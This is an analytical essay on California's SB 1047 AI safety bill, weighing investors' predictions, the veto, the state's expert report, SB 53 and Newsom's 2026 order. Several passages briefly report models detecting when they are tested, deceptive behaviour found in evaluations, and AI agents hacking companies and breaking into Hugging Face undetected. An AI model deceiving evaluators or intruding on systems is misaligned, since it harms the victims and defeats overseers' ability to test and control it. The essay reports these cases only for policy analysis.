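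Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which indicates how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use it to set common limits on how far they advance before they can adequately understand and monitor their systems. A developer could not stay within such a limit just by using fewer operations, because more efficient pretraining lowers the loss. But Kaplan points out that the measure omits reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things.

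A developer also cannot measure a model's loss before training it, although the developer can try to predict it. A law could use compute to decide who must take precautions before training, and tests of the finished model to decide what happens afterwards. But finding the dangerous models that a compute threshold misses would require testing smaller models too, including those made by startups.

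## What investors predicted the bill would cost

Investors already saw the burden on startups as the bill's main fault, and covering smaller models would have added to it. In June 2024, the startup incubator Y Combinator sent Wiener a letter in which more than 140 AI founders warned that the bill "could gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent", according to Geek News Central's *'Little Tech' Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento* (2024). Fortune reported that Andreessen Horowitz published an open letter at about the same time, predicting a "downstream chilling effect" on AI investment and small businesses.

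Wiener replied to both on 1 July, and Andreessen Horowitz answered him on 2 August. The firm predicted that SB 1047 would expose founders to criminal penalties, load startups with legal costs, drive companies out of California and weaken the United States against China.

The National Venture Capital Association made much the same case four days later, but its letter is weak as independent evidence. It quoted a test for "hazardous capability" that was no longer in the bill and an outdated formula for the fines. Its warning of "severe unintended consequences that could stifle innovation, harm California's economy" had already appeared word for word in R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, which several opponents signed in June.

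### Whether founders could have gone to jail

Y Combinator's most alarming claim was that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false". Legislators removed the disputed clause in August.

The 3 July text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have required a company with a covered model to certify every year that it was complying with its duties. The chief technology officer or someone more senior, not ordinary programmers, would have had to sign the certification under penalty of perjury. The bill used "developer" to mean the person or company responsible for training the model, which may have added to the confusion about who had to sign.

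The Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction on perjury, *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury (Pen. Code, § 118)* (2025), requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false and intended to make a false statement. Someone who honestly but mistakenly believed the statement was true is not guilty.

In this claim, Y Combinator treated a failure to foresee misuse as though it were perjury. If an officer certifies that a model's tests found no serious help with weapons, and a terrorist later uses the model in a way nobody had thought of, the officer has not committed perjury. The same statement would be a lie, and could lead to prison, if the officer had seen test results showing the opposite.

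Wiener's description of perjury as "an intentional lie" was slightly too simple, because under California law a person who states something as fact without knowing whether it is true can also be guilty. An officer who swore that the company had tested its model, without having checked, might be guilty of perjury. The sentence is two, three or four years, according to Justia's copy of the penal code. An officer could avoid this risk by checking, and by writing "we believe" where the company was unsure.

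Andreessen Horowitz conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about purposeful conduct, but then gave a general definition of wilfulness that omits the requirement that a person know a statement is false. It therefore feared that company officers could be prosecuted for omitting "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood". Omitting a danger that nobody at their company had considered would not have been perjury.

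*Block SB 1047*, an opponent's post on From the New World, quotes a Senate committee's estimate that widening the perjury law would cost counties "hundreds of thousands of dollars" for incarceration, enough for only a few prisoners. Brookings adds that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges because intent is hard to prove, although some critics worried about an ambitious prosecutor.

### Why sworn statements might have been uninformative

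The firm had a much better argument about the same clause. The officer would have had to swear to the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms a model might reasonably cause, and to assess the risk that the company's precautions would fail. Nobody can be sure of such forecasts. An officer has little to fear from listing a danger that never materialises, but may have to explain an omission after a disaster.

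Andreessen Horowitz therefore predicted that lawyers would tell companies to include a "litany of risks". A company that listed sixty things that "may" happen would be safer in court than one that ranked three dangers by importance and admitted that its safeguards against one of them were poor, but the state would learn almost nothing from the longer list.

As evidence, the firm cited a study of financial reporting by Joost Impink and colleagues. They found that beyond a certain point, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by financial analysts. The study covered only the amount of information companies published, so it supports only that part of the argument. The part about the threat of perjury follows from the officer's incentives and is convincing without a study.

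The officer also had to describe the testing and the documents reviewed and, from 2028, attach an auditor's report. A supporter could argue that these parts of the certification were harder to pad, but the state would also have wanted the company's frank opinion of its own model, and the threat of prison discouraged officers from giving one. Removing the perjury clause reduced this problem but didn't end it, because a signed statement can still be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Legislators could have asked for rough probabilities and protected honest estimates from liability.

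### Fines and legal costs

Wiener misstated an important part of his own bill when he told the investors that the attorney general could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The July text allowed fines for any violation from January 2026, whether or not anyone was hurt. Only court orders to change, shut down or delete a model required actual harm or an imminent threat. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, described the limit on fines as a change made in August.

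Andreessen Horowitz was therefore right that SB 1047 created new liability, and its letter could have emphasized this more. A company might have faced a $10 million fine for an inadequate safety protocol even if its model had never harmed anyone, whereas ordinary negligence law requires an injury before anyone has a claim.

The firm was wrong about who would be liable. It wrote that "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it" would be subject to the law, but a startup that made small changes would not have counted as a developer, so it would have had nothing to certify.

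Y Combinator also claimed that courts could apply the bill to "pedestrian software". The bill's definition of artificial intelligence was broad, and Andreessen Horowitz complained that it used words such as "outputs" and "influence" without defining them. This mattered little in practice, because training ordinary software takes far less than the bill's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power.

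Compliance would have been a greater burden for the smaller companies that the bill did cover. A hypothetical compliance cost of $3 million per model would add 3 percent to a $100 million training run but only 0.3 percent to a $1 billion one. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that large companies have "armies of lawyers" and that even well-funded startups spend most of their money on computing power. Its source for the claim about startups was an article about OpenAI's possible $5 billion loss that year, which is weak evidence about a small company's legal budget.

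Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, which makes it hard to believe that it was mainly a scheme to protect large companies. They might still have gained on smaller rivals while disliking the cost.

Supporters were also confident about costs they hadn't measured. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the requirements were "not onerous", because they applied only to very expensive models and resembled what developers already claimed to do. Wiener likewise relied on the companies' voluntary promises to test. But testing is only part of the expense. Outside audits also cost money, and a company can't drop a legal duty when it becomes inconvenient, as it can a voluntary promise. Neither Wiener in his letter nor the firm in its reply estimated the cost of compliance.

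The best evidence that the bill's costs would be modest came from Anthropic, which expected to pay some of them. After the August amendments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to TechYes. This was one company's judgment of the amended bill, and OpenAI, which would also have had to comply, reached the opposite conclusion.

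### Whether companies would have left California

Y Combinator thought the bill gave developers "a massive incentive" to leave California, because companies elsewhere would be free of its burden. Andreessen Horowitz partner Anjney Midha (2024) went further in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, predicting that "most startups will simply have to relocate".

Wiener answered that moving would achieve nothing, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered. The July text was less clear. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that its definition of a developer mentioned neither California nor doing business there.

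The firm drew two conclusions from this omission that are hard to reconcile. It argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened commerce across the country, and also that developers could escape it by moving to another state. If a court had read the bill as applying only to conduct inside California, developers could have escaped by moving, but the bill would have burdened other states much less. If the court had instead read it as Wiener did, a company could have escaped only by giving up its Californian customers. The Supreme Court allowed a rule of that kind in 2023, in a case the firm cites, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even if the pigs were raised in other states.

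As evidence that companies would leave, the firm noted that California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, and that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs. It also named Apple, HP and Tesla as companies that had moved their headquarters or built major facilities elsewhere. These facts show that companies do leave, but not how many left because of regulation rather than taxes, house prices or the layoffs that followed the pandemic boom. In the same letter, the firm wrote that AI was creating jobs in California "at record scale", and the venture capital association counted 850 Californian AI startups that had raised $31 billion in 2024.

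OpenAI, which the bill would have covered, wrote in August that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* reported, from an anonymous source, that the company had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices. This report is better evidence than a general prediction because it describes a decision, though a company can pause talks at little expense and easily resume them.

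### Where the money has gone since

NVCA (2026) reports that California companies received $191.2 billion in venture capital in 2025, about 60 percent of the national total, almost entirely because of AI. Texas companies received $12.8 billion and Florida companies $7.2 billion. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) cites a review that put the Bay Area's share of North American AI venture funding at over 70 percent, though AI startups were spreading across the country.

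Dollar totals are a poor guide to what small companies are doing. In the first quarter of 2026, investors put $195.6 billion into just five companies (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026). The number of deals is more useful. PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) found that the Bay Area had 22 percent of American deals in the first three quarters of 2025, its second-highest share in a decade.

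These figures count against the firm's broader claim that California's existing rules were already driving the technology industry away. They can't refute the prediction about SB 1047, because the bill never took effect. An opponent of the bill could say that California boomed because Newsom vetoed it.

There has been no visible exodus of AI companies from California since SB 53, the state's 2025 safety law, took effect in January 2026. This weakens the claim that any state safety law would drive them out. But SB 53 is milder than SB 1047. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, with no release ban or yearly outside audit, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. The companies' response to it therefore doesn't show how they would have responded to SB 1047's audits, shutdown duties and fines ten times as large.

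The data since January are also too noisy to show a small effect. *Rocket fuel* (Bishop, 2026) reports that American venture funding fell 40 percent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, while Seattle-area startups raised a record $3.5 billion. If SB 53 had cost California 2 percent of its 2025 total, the loss would have been $3.8 billion. That is more than Seattle's record quarter, but nobody could have distinguished it from swings that large. The association's warning that "even a slight migration" would hurt state revenue is therefore almost impossible to check, unlike Midha's claim about most startups.

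However, New York recently overtook the Bay Area in the number of funds closed by newer venture managers, for the first time in 20 years, according to Robbins (2026), in *As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge*. The figure covers where investors raise funds, not where AI companies work, and the headline suggests that AI's dominance of San Francisco caused the shift.

### Losing ground to China

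Andreessen Horowitz called 2024 "the worst time" to burden American developers, because Chinese companies were rapidly catching up. The firm described the competition fairly, and Chinese open-weight models have since moved ahead of American ones even though SB 1047 never became law. But the firm did not estimate how much the bill would slow developers down. Its readers could not tell whether to expect a year's delay, which would matter a great deal in a close race, or two weeks for tests that a company would have run anyway, which would hardly matter.

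The firm also warned of developers leaving for other countries, "including China". It gave no example of an American AI company considering such a move, and a company that moved to China would have faced a much more intrusive government.

The duty to protect models against theft, which the firm listed as a burden, might have helped preserve the American lead. A Chinese company that stole an American model's weights would avoid the cost of training, so some spending on security should count as a benefit.

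### The standard of proof

The firm's letter barely addresses how likely a catastrophe was. The firm called the bill's benefits to California "essentially nil", mainly because weapons attacks and large cyberattacks were already crimes, but that doesn't show how likely such attacks were. Yet its constitutional argument relied on a test under which courts weigh a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, and nobody can call those benefits negligible without some view of how much harm the law would prevent.

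Midha came closer to giving such a view. He thought it "highly unlikely" that models would go rogue and make weapons, and called the safety concerns "largely science fiction". But he accepted that models may let criminals "increase the speed and scale of their attacks". That concession is important because one of the bill's critical harms was a familiar kind of cyberattack on a much larger scale.

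About economic damage the firm was far more certain. Legal risk would "undoubtedly" chill development, and the bill "will hurt California's economy".

| Prediction | Main evidence offered | What has tested it |
|---|---|---|
| The perjury clause would deter developers | The firm's reading of the clause | Nothing, since legislators removed it |
| Certifications would become defensive lists | A study of financial disclosure | Nothing |
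| Legal costs would favour large companies | An article on OpenAI's spending | Nothing directly |
| Companies would leave California | State rankings, and three companies that moved or expanded elsewhere | SB 53, a much milder law |
| America would lose ground to China | News that Chinese models were catching up | Nothing that isolates the bill's effect |

Midha dismissed the supporters' concerns as "theoretical", and his colleague Martin Casado later wanted lawmakers to identify the marginal risk of AI before they departed from existing rules. The firm's own forecasts would mostly fail an equivalent test, which would be to identify the marginal cost of SB 1047. The decisions by Apple, HP and Tesla to move or expand elsewhere reflect, at most, the total cost of doing business in California. The firm did not estimate how many companies would leave because of the bill or the value of what they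 would have built.

Investors who predicted that companies would leave California had less excuse for giving no figures than the people forecasting catastrophes. There is no record of past AI-made epidemics, but California has passed many business regulations, and researchers could compare how many companies left after each. Wiener cited the state's privacy law when he wrote that such warnings "never" come true. He gave no figures either, and "never" is too strong, because Tesla had recently moved its headquarters out of the state.

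A legislator could reasonably have accepted weaker evidence for the economic costs, because audits and lawyers obviously cost money. That justifies believing the bill would impose some cost, but not that companies would leave California in large numbers. Supporters had better evidence about startups, because the bill's text set a $100 million floor. Both sides were guessing about the cost to companies above that floor.

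### Financial interests

Andreessen Horowitz disclosed in its letter that it had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, so a law that made them less valuable would have cost it money. Y Combinator was in a similar position, since about half of the startups it supported were working on AI.

Li, one of the bill's best-known academic critics, didn't mention in her Fortune article that the firm had also invested in World Labs, the startup she founded, according to Lovely in *Lies and deception*. Ng ran AI Fund, which starts and finances AI companies. LeCun worked for Meta, which would probably have had to comply with the bill and whose strategy depended on releasing open models.

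The bill's supporters had interests too. Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm was one of the bill's three sponsors. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, which sells AI security testing and could have gained customers from a law requiring tests. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that strongly supported the bill, reports that he gave up about $20 million of equity in an AI company after critics called it a conflict of interest. Hendrycks also advised xAI, whose owner, Elon Musk, backed the bill and competes with OpenAI. The Center for AI Safety had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

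A financial interest matters most when readers can't check a claim themselves. Andreessen Horowitz based its statement that early-stage startups "routinely" spent over $100 million on training on private knowledge of the companies it funds. The firm probably knew more about startups than most legislators, but it had a reason to exaggerate, so readers should have asked for examples. The same goes for a sponsor's assurance that testing would be cheap, if the sponsor's director could profit from selling tests.

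Lovely reports that in November 2023 the firm claimed in a letter to President Biden that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of understanding how AI models work inside, had been "resolved". Casado later withdrew the claim. That is a reason to check the firm's technical statements carefully, though Lovely was himself campaigning against the firm's account of the bill.

Arguments are different, because readers can check the steps themselves. Y Combinator's claim about jail fails because of what perjury requires, no matter who makes it. The point about defensive lists would be equally good coming from a supporter of the bill.

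## The veto and California's later expert report

On 15 August 2024, eight fellow Democrats from California's congressional delegation wrote to Governor Newsom, making some of the opponents' arguments and asking him to veto the bill. The signatories included Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, according to a later letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the August amendments the same day, and the first amended text appeared four days later. Roll Call (2024) quotes Lofgren as telling Newsom that the bill had "very little public safety benefit".

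Nancy Pelosi then joined them, calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", as Fortune (2024) reported. Her statement cited Li, whose article that month had called the bill well-intended. Politico suggested another motive, that Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi told KQED that her opposition had "nothing to do with elections".

After the veto, Ng thanked Li and Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, which she co-directed, for having "connected with politicians". *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, a joint letter published by NetChoice in late August and also by R Street, said its signatories agreed with the eight members of Congress. Newsom therefore heard similar objections from researchers, politicians who had listened to researchers, and lobby groups that cited those politicians. This showed him how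 broad the opposition was, but the later letters added little evidence about the bill itself.

### What Newsom accepted and rejected

Newsom (2024) explained the veto in a message to the state Senate on 29 September, raising two main objections. The first was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. The second, close to Ng's argument about uses, was that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

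Wiener replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the governor was criticizing the bill for going both too far and not far enough. Those criticisms are compatible, since a law can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. But the danger of small models is an odd reason for a veto, because the veto left both small and large models without new rules. Newsom also gave no example, date or evidence for his prediction about small models. Gains in efficiency have since made the prediction look sensible, but when he wrote it, it was as speculative as the forecast in the bill's findings.

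His second objection partly misdescribed the bill. The safety duties fell on a model's developer, not on a business that used the model to sort its emails. Distinguishing high-risk from ordinary settings also does little to identify weapons risks, because someone could ask an ordinary chatbot for help with a pathogen.

Newsom left several of the best-known objections out of his veto message. He did not mention open-source developers, universities, startups or the shutdown requirement. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he did not predict that any would leave. Li's main worries may have influenced him, directly or through Congress, but he did not give them as reasons.

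Newsom also disagreed with opponents "who say there's no problem here to solve" and with those who thought California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. The members of Congress who opposed the bill had offered federal work as the alternative, according to Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024). In a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren still praised the veto and repeated that the federal government should handle the issue.

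### A request for better forecasts

Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, and wrote that developers had to adopt safety protocols. But in the same paragraph, he refused to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

He did not define that phrase. But an analysis of the trajectory of AI's capabilities has to include a forecast of where they are heading, and "empirical" means that the forecast should be based on measurements. Newsom had just ruled out waiting for the harm itself, so researchers would have to measure something that comes earlier. They could track how successive models score on tests of hacking or virology and how quickly the scores rise, then estimate when a model is likely to become good enough to give an attacker serious help.

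The bill's supporters had provided little of what Newsom described. The legislature's findings did not include a date by which the harms were expected, and the letter from Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues did not include a test for them. Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill lacked an empirical basis. He had evidence that models were improving and the opinion of experts that danger was near, but nobody had combined these into a forecast that a sceptic could check. METR's later measurements of how long a task AI models can complete are closer to what Newsom wanted, although they cover general software work rather than attacks.

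Wiener also complained that the governor's office had not raised these criticisms in time to amend the bill. That would be a fair complaint about almost any veto on technical grounds. Newsom's standard was one-sided. By leaving the largest models without these rules for another year or more, he assumed that nothing terrible would happen in the meantime, and he offered no trajectory analysis to support that either.

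In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Ng quoted the veto message's words about trajectory analysis and its praise for federal work on "demonstrable risks" as support for regulation based on science instead of science fiction. He omitted the start of the same paragraph, where Newsom agreed with Wiener about not waiting, and the start of the next, where Newsom disagreed with people who saw no problem. Ng's readers could easily have concluded that Newsom thought the risks were unscientific, when in fact he thought they were real and wanted a better forecast of them.

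### How the California Report treated harms nobody had seen

Newsom asked Li to lead a group that would advise the state on suitable safeguards, together with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley. The group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. CalMatters reported that the draft was earning praise. The group published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), on 17 June.

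The report involved people from both sides of the dispute over SB 1047. Bengio and Lessig, who had supported the bill, reviewed the draft, as did Narayanan, who had argued that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of extinction risk. Dawn Song, whose research plan Ng had recommended in his letter celebrating the veto, was a senior adviser. The group took no position on any particular bill.

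Bommasani and colleagues thought the science of testing AI was too immature to rely on randomised trials, as evidence-based policy in medicine often does. They therefore accepted a wider range of evidence, including historical comparisons, simulations, and adversarial tests in which people try to make a system misbehave. For the historical comparisons, they looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, and relied partly on documents written at the time.

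One of the report's three main cases is the early internet, whose designers built it for a small, trusted community. Researchers were calling for better security by the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines on the network, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10 percent of them. Governments mostly responded to individual incidents, and many of the weaknesses survived into the commercial internet. The second is the tobacco industry, which paid for campaigns to cast doubt on the evidence that smoking was harmful while its own research confirmed the harm.

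The third case, about energy companies, is the closest to the dispute over SB 1047. In 1968 a study for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that evidence should include well-founded predictions as well as harms that have already happened. They added that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do enormous damage.

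This is a good answer to NetChoice's complaint of "no real-world examples", but it doesn't show that the predictions about AI were well founded. Physicists could calculate the force of a nuclear explosion from tested theory, and climate researchers had both physics and decades of measurements. No comparable theory connects a model's score on a virology test to the chance of an epidemic.

The choice of cases is also a problem, because the warnings in all three came true. A balanced history would have included some false alarms, such as OpenAI's warning about GPT-2. The cases show that predictions of unprecedented harm can be right and that companies sometimes know about the danger first, but they don't show how often such predictions are wrong. Bommasani and colleagues were careful not to accuse AI companies of behaving like tobacco companies, and noted that many had already published safety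 plans.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy also said that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto, and again between the report's draft and final versions. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early warning level for help with serious cyberattacks. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Other research suggested that models could often detect when they were being tested, so tests might understate the danger.

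Most of this evidence came from companies describing their own products. Companies may exaggerate a model's abilities to impress investors, or play down its dangers to avoid regulation. Bommasani and colleagues wanted outside evaluators partly for this reason. They also acknowledged that the deceptive behaviour that researchers had found in tests probably posed no immediate risk.

Bommasani and colleagues did not provide the trajectory analysis Newsom had asked for. They described nine months of progress but did not estimate when a catastrophe might become possible or how likely it was. They cited an international panel led by Bengio, which had found that experts disagreed over whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, with some evidence for each view. Some experts thought the worst risks were decades away, and others thought they could arrive within months. Newsom's experts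 mostly recommended laws that would help people make better forecasts, though he had wanted those forecasts before he would approve a law.

### What the experts recommended

Bommasani and colleagues mainly recommended that developers publish more about their training data, safety and security practices, tests, and the effects of their models. A 2024 index had given major developers average openness scores of 34 percent on training data, 31 percent on how they reduced risks, and 15 percent on their models' effects on the public. The researchers argued that publication alone would not be enough, because outsiders also needed to check companies' claims.

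Companies' terms of service often deterred researchers from looking for safety flaws, since those who did could lose access to a model or face legal action. The group recommended a "safe harbor" to protect researchers doing this work in the public interest. It also suggested that whistleblower protection cover dangerous conduct that breaks no law, such as releasing a model in violation of the company's own safety policy.

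The report also proposed a system for reporting incidents, like those for aircraft and vaccines. Developers would have to report certain events, and users could report them voluntarily. The list of reportable events would start short, to avoid overwhelming officials, and grow as they learned what mattered.

The group thought companies could publish much of this information at little cost because they already had it. Like the supporters of SB 1047, it did not estimate what its own proposals would cost. It noted that a federal system for reporting cyber incidents would cost billions of dollars over ten years, but expected the benefits to be greater. It also warned that people often fail to report incidents even when the law requires them to.

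Newsom had suggested judging a system by its "actual risks" instead of its size. Bommasani and colleagues found this promising in principle, but there was little agreement about which tests to trust. They concluded that lawmakers should use training compute, if at all, only as an easy first filter before other tests. They also warned against general measures of a company's size, because DeepSeek had shown that a small company could build an influential and potentially risky model.

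### Whether Li changed her position

The California Report has a very different tone from the article Li published in August 2024, but it contradicts little of what she wrote there.

| Li's objection to SB 1047 | Treatment in the California Report |
|---|---|
| Developers can't foresee every misuse | Proposes disclosure, outside tests and incident reports, with no new liability for misuse |
| A "kill switch" would frighten open-source developers | Does not recommend one |
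| The threshold is arbitrary | Calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and compute inadequate on its own |
| Open-source work and universities would suffer | Describes benefits and risks of open models, and recommends protection for outside researchers |
| The bill neglects bias and deepfakes | Counts both as established harms, but concentrates on the most capable models |

Li's article and the California Report, which she co-led, differ most in how much attention they give to catastrophes. In her article, Li did not examine how an AI-assisted attack might happen or how likely it was. The California Report reviews evidence about biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and acknowledges that doing nothing could be extremely harmful if the people most worried about extreme risks are right.

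Li's co-authors probably account for some of the change. More than twenty people worked on the California Report, and it is impossible to tell which parts were hers. In February 2025, while the group was preparing its draft, she was still urging policymakers to rely on science instead of science fiction and to support open-source developers and universities.

In August 2024 Li was arguing against a particular bill, but a month later Newsom asked her group what principles should guide a better one. Someone can consistently oppose a release ban and support compulsory disclosure. Li had never denied that serious harm was possible.

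There is no good evidence that Li came to regret opposing SB 1047. But by co-leading the California Report, she put her name to the view that lawmakers should sometimes act on predictions of harms that haven't happened yet. Opponents who had used her article to dismiss such harms could no longer count on her support for doing so.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

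| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Required, with a redacted public copy | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |
| Duty of reasonable care against critical harm | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No |
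| Full shutdown | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Largest fines | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, or 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

The law still concerns catastrophes. Its definition covers incidents with about 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). SB 1047 set no number for "mass casualties", and its financial threshold was $500 million.

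Several new provisions in SB 53 resemble the experts' recommendations. According to a summary of the bill reproduced by the law firm Sidley, both developers and members of the public could report critical safety incidents to the state. Large developers also have to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But SB 53 did not require the outside evaluations that the experts had called essential. It also used revenue to decide which companies had heavier duties, although the experts had warned against general measures of company size.

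SB 53's changes from SB 1047 mostly match the objections about burdens. Li had objected to the shutdown requirement, Ng to the responsibility for other people's misuse, and investors to the cost of compliance for small companies. Other opponents made some of the same points, so nobody can say which of them persuaded the legislature. The more basic objections had less effect, since SB 53 still regulates the development of models and still targets harms that have never happened.

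Newsom's two objections to SB 1047 also apply to SB 53. It omits smaller models, as SB 1047 did, and its duties don't depend on whether a system operates in a high-risk setting. The revenue threshold narrows it further. A defender of the governor could reasonably say that poor targeting matters less when the duties are light. But that defense suggests he objected to SB 1047 more for how much it demanded of developers than for which models it covered.

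Andreessen Horowitz criticized SB 53 less harshly than it had SB 1047. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, said the law had some thoughtful provisions for startups, but objected that it still regulated how companies develop AI and set a precedent for states to lead where, in his view, the federal government should. Ng seems to have written little about SB 53, but in July 2025 he was disappointed that Congress had dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation that would probably have blocked laws like it.

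### Newsom's 2026 order

SB 53 had been in force for less than nine months when Newsom asked for ways to strengthen it. His order of 18 September 2026, *Executive Order N-9-26*, cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI and AI agents that hacked other companies, some of them undetected for months. It asked the Government Operations Agency for advice by 16 November on four possible changes to the law:

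- placing independent verification organisations inside the laboratories of large developers;
- having outsiders verify the safety documents that companies file;
- requiring a "kill switch", with regular checks that it works;
- extending incident reports to cover more cases of lost control.

Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that some of these ideas came from the bill Newsom had vetoed. The order itself did not require AI companies to have a kill switch or do anything else. In it, Newsom asked whether such requirements were technically feasible and likely to work, which he could also have asked in 2024.

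The last item on the list would close a gap in SB 53, which generally required developers to report a loss of control only if it caused death or bodily injury. OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face. SB 1047's broader definition might have covered that incident.

The agency's recommendations appeared on 18 November and went further than SB 1047. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the governor's office, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent tests during training, development and deployment. It could order a dangerous model shut down immediately in an emergency. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

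SB 1047 had no such limit on self-improvement. Legislators had also removed the express power to have a model shut down before the bill reached Newsom, but his administration was now recommending an emergency version of that power.

Newsom had changed his mind more about several of the bill's remedies than about the danger. He had already written in 2024 that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He did act before one, but the order relies mainly on recent incidents, not on a forecast of what AI would soon be able to do. Politics may also have mattered. Kuang describes Newsom as a likely presidential contender in 2028, and Newsom contrasted California's plans with President Trump's reluctance to regulate.

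Investors and founders were still enthusiastic about that reluctance, and KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) described them as "ebullient" at an industry event in San Francisco that autumn. Meanwhile, Cuéllar and Singer, who had helped write the California Report, were studying how the state was implementing SB 53. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), they and Ziosi argued that California's choices would affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

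The legislature would have to change the law for most of the November recommendations to take effect. The proposed baseline standards could revive the dispute over startups because they would apply to every AI company, without SB 1047's $100 million floor.
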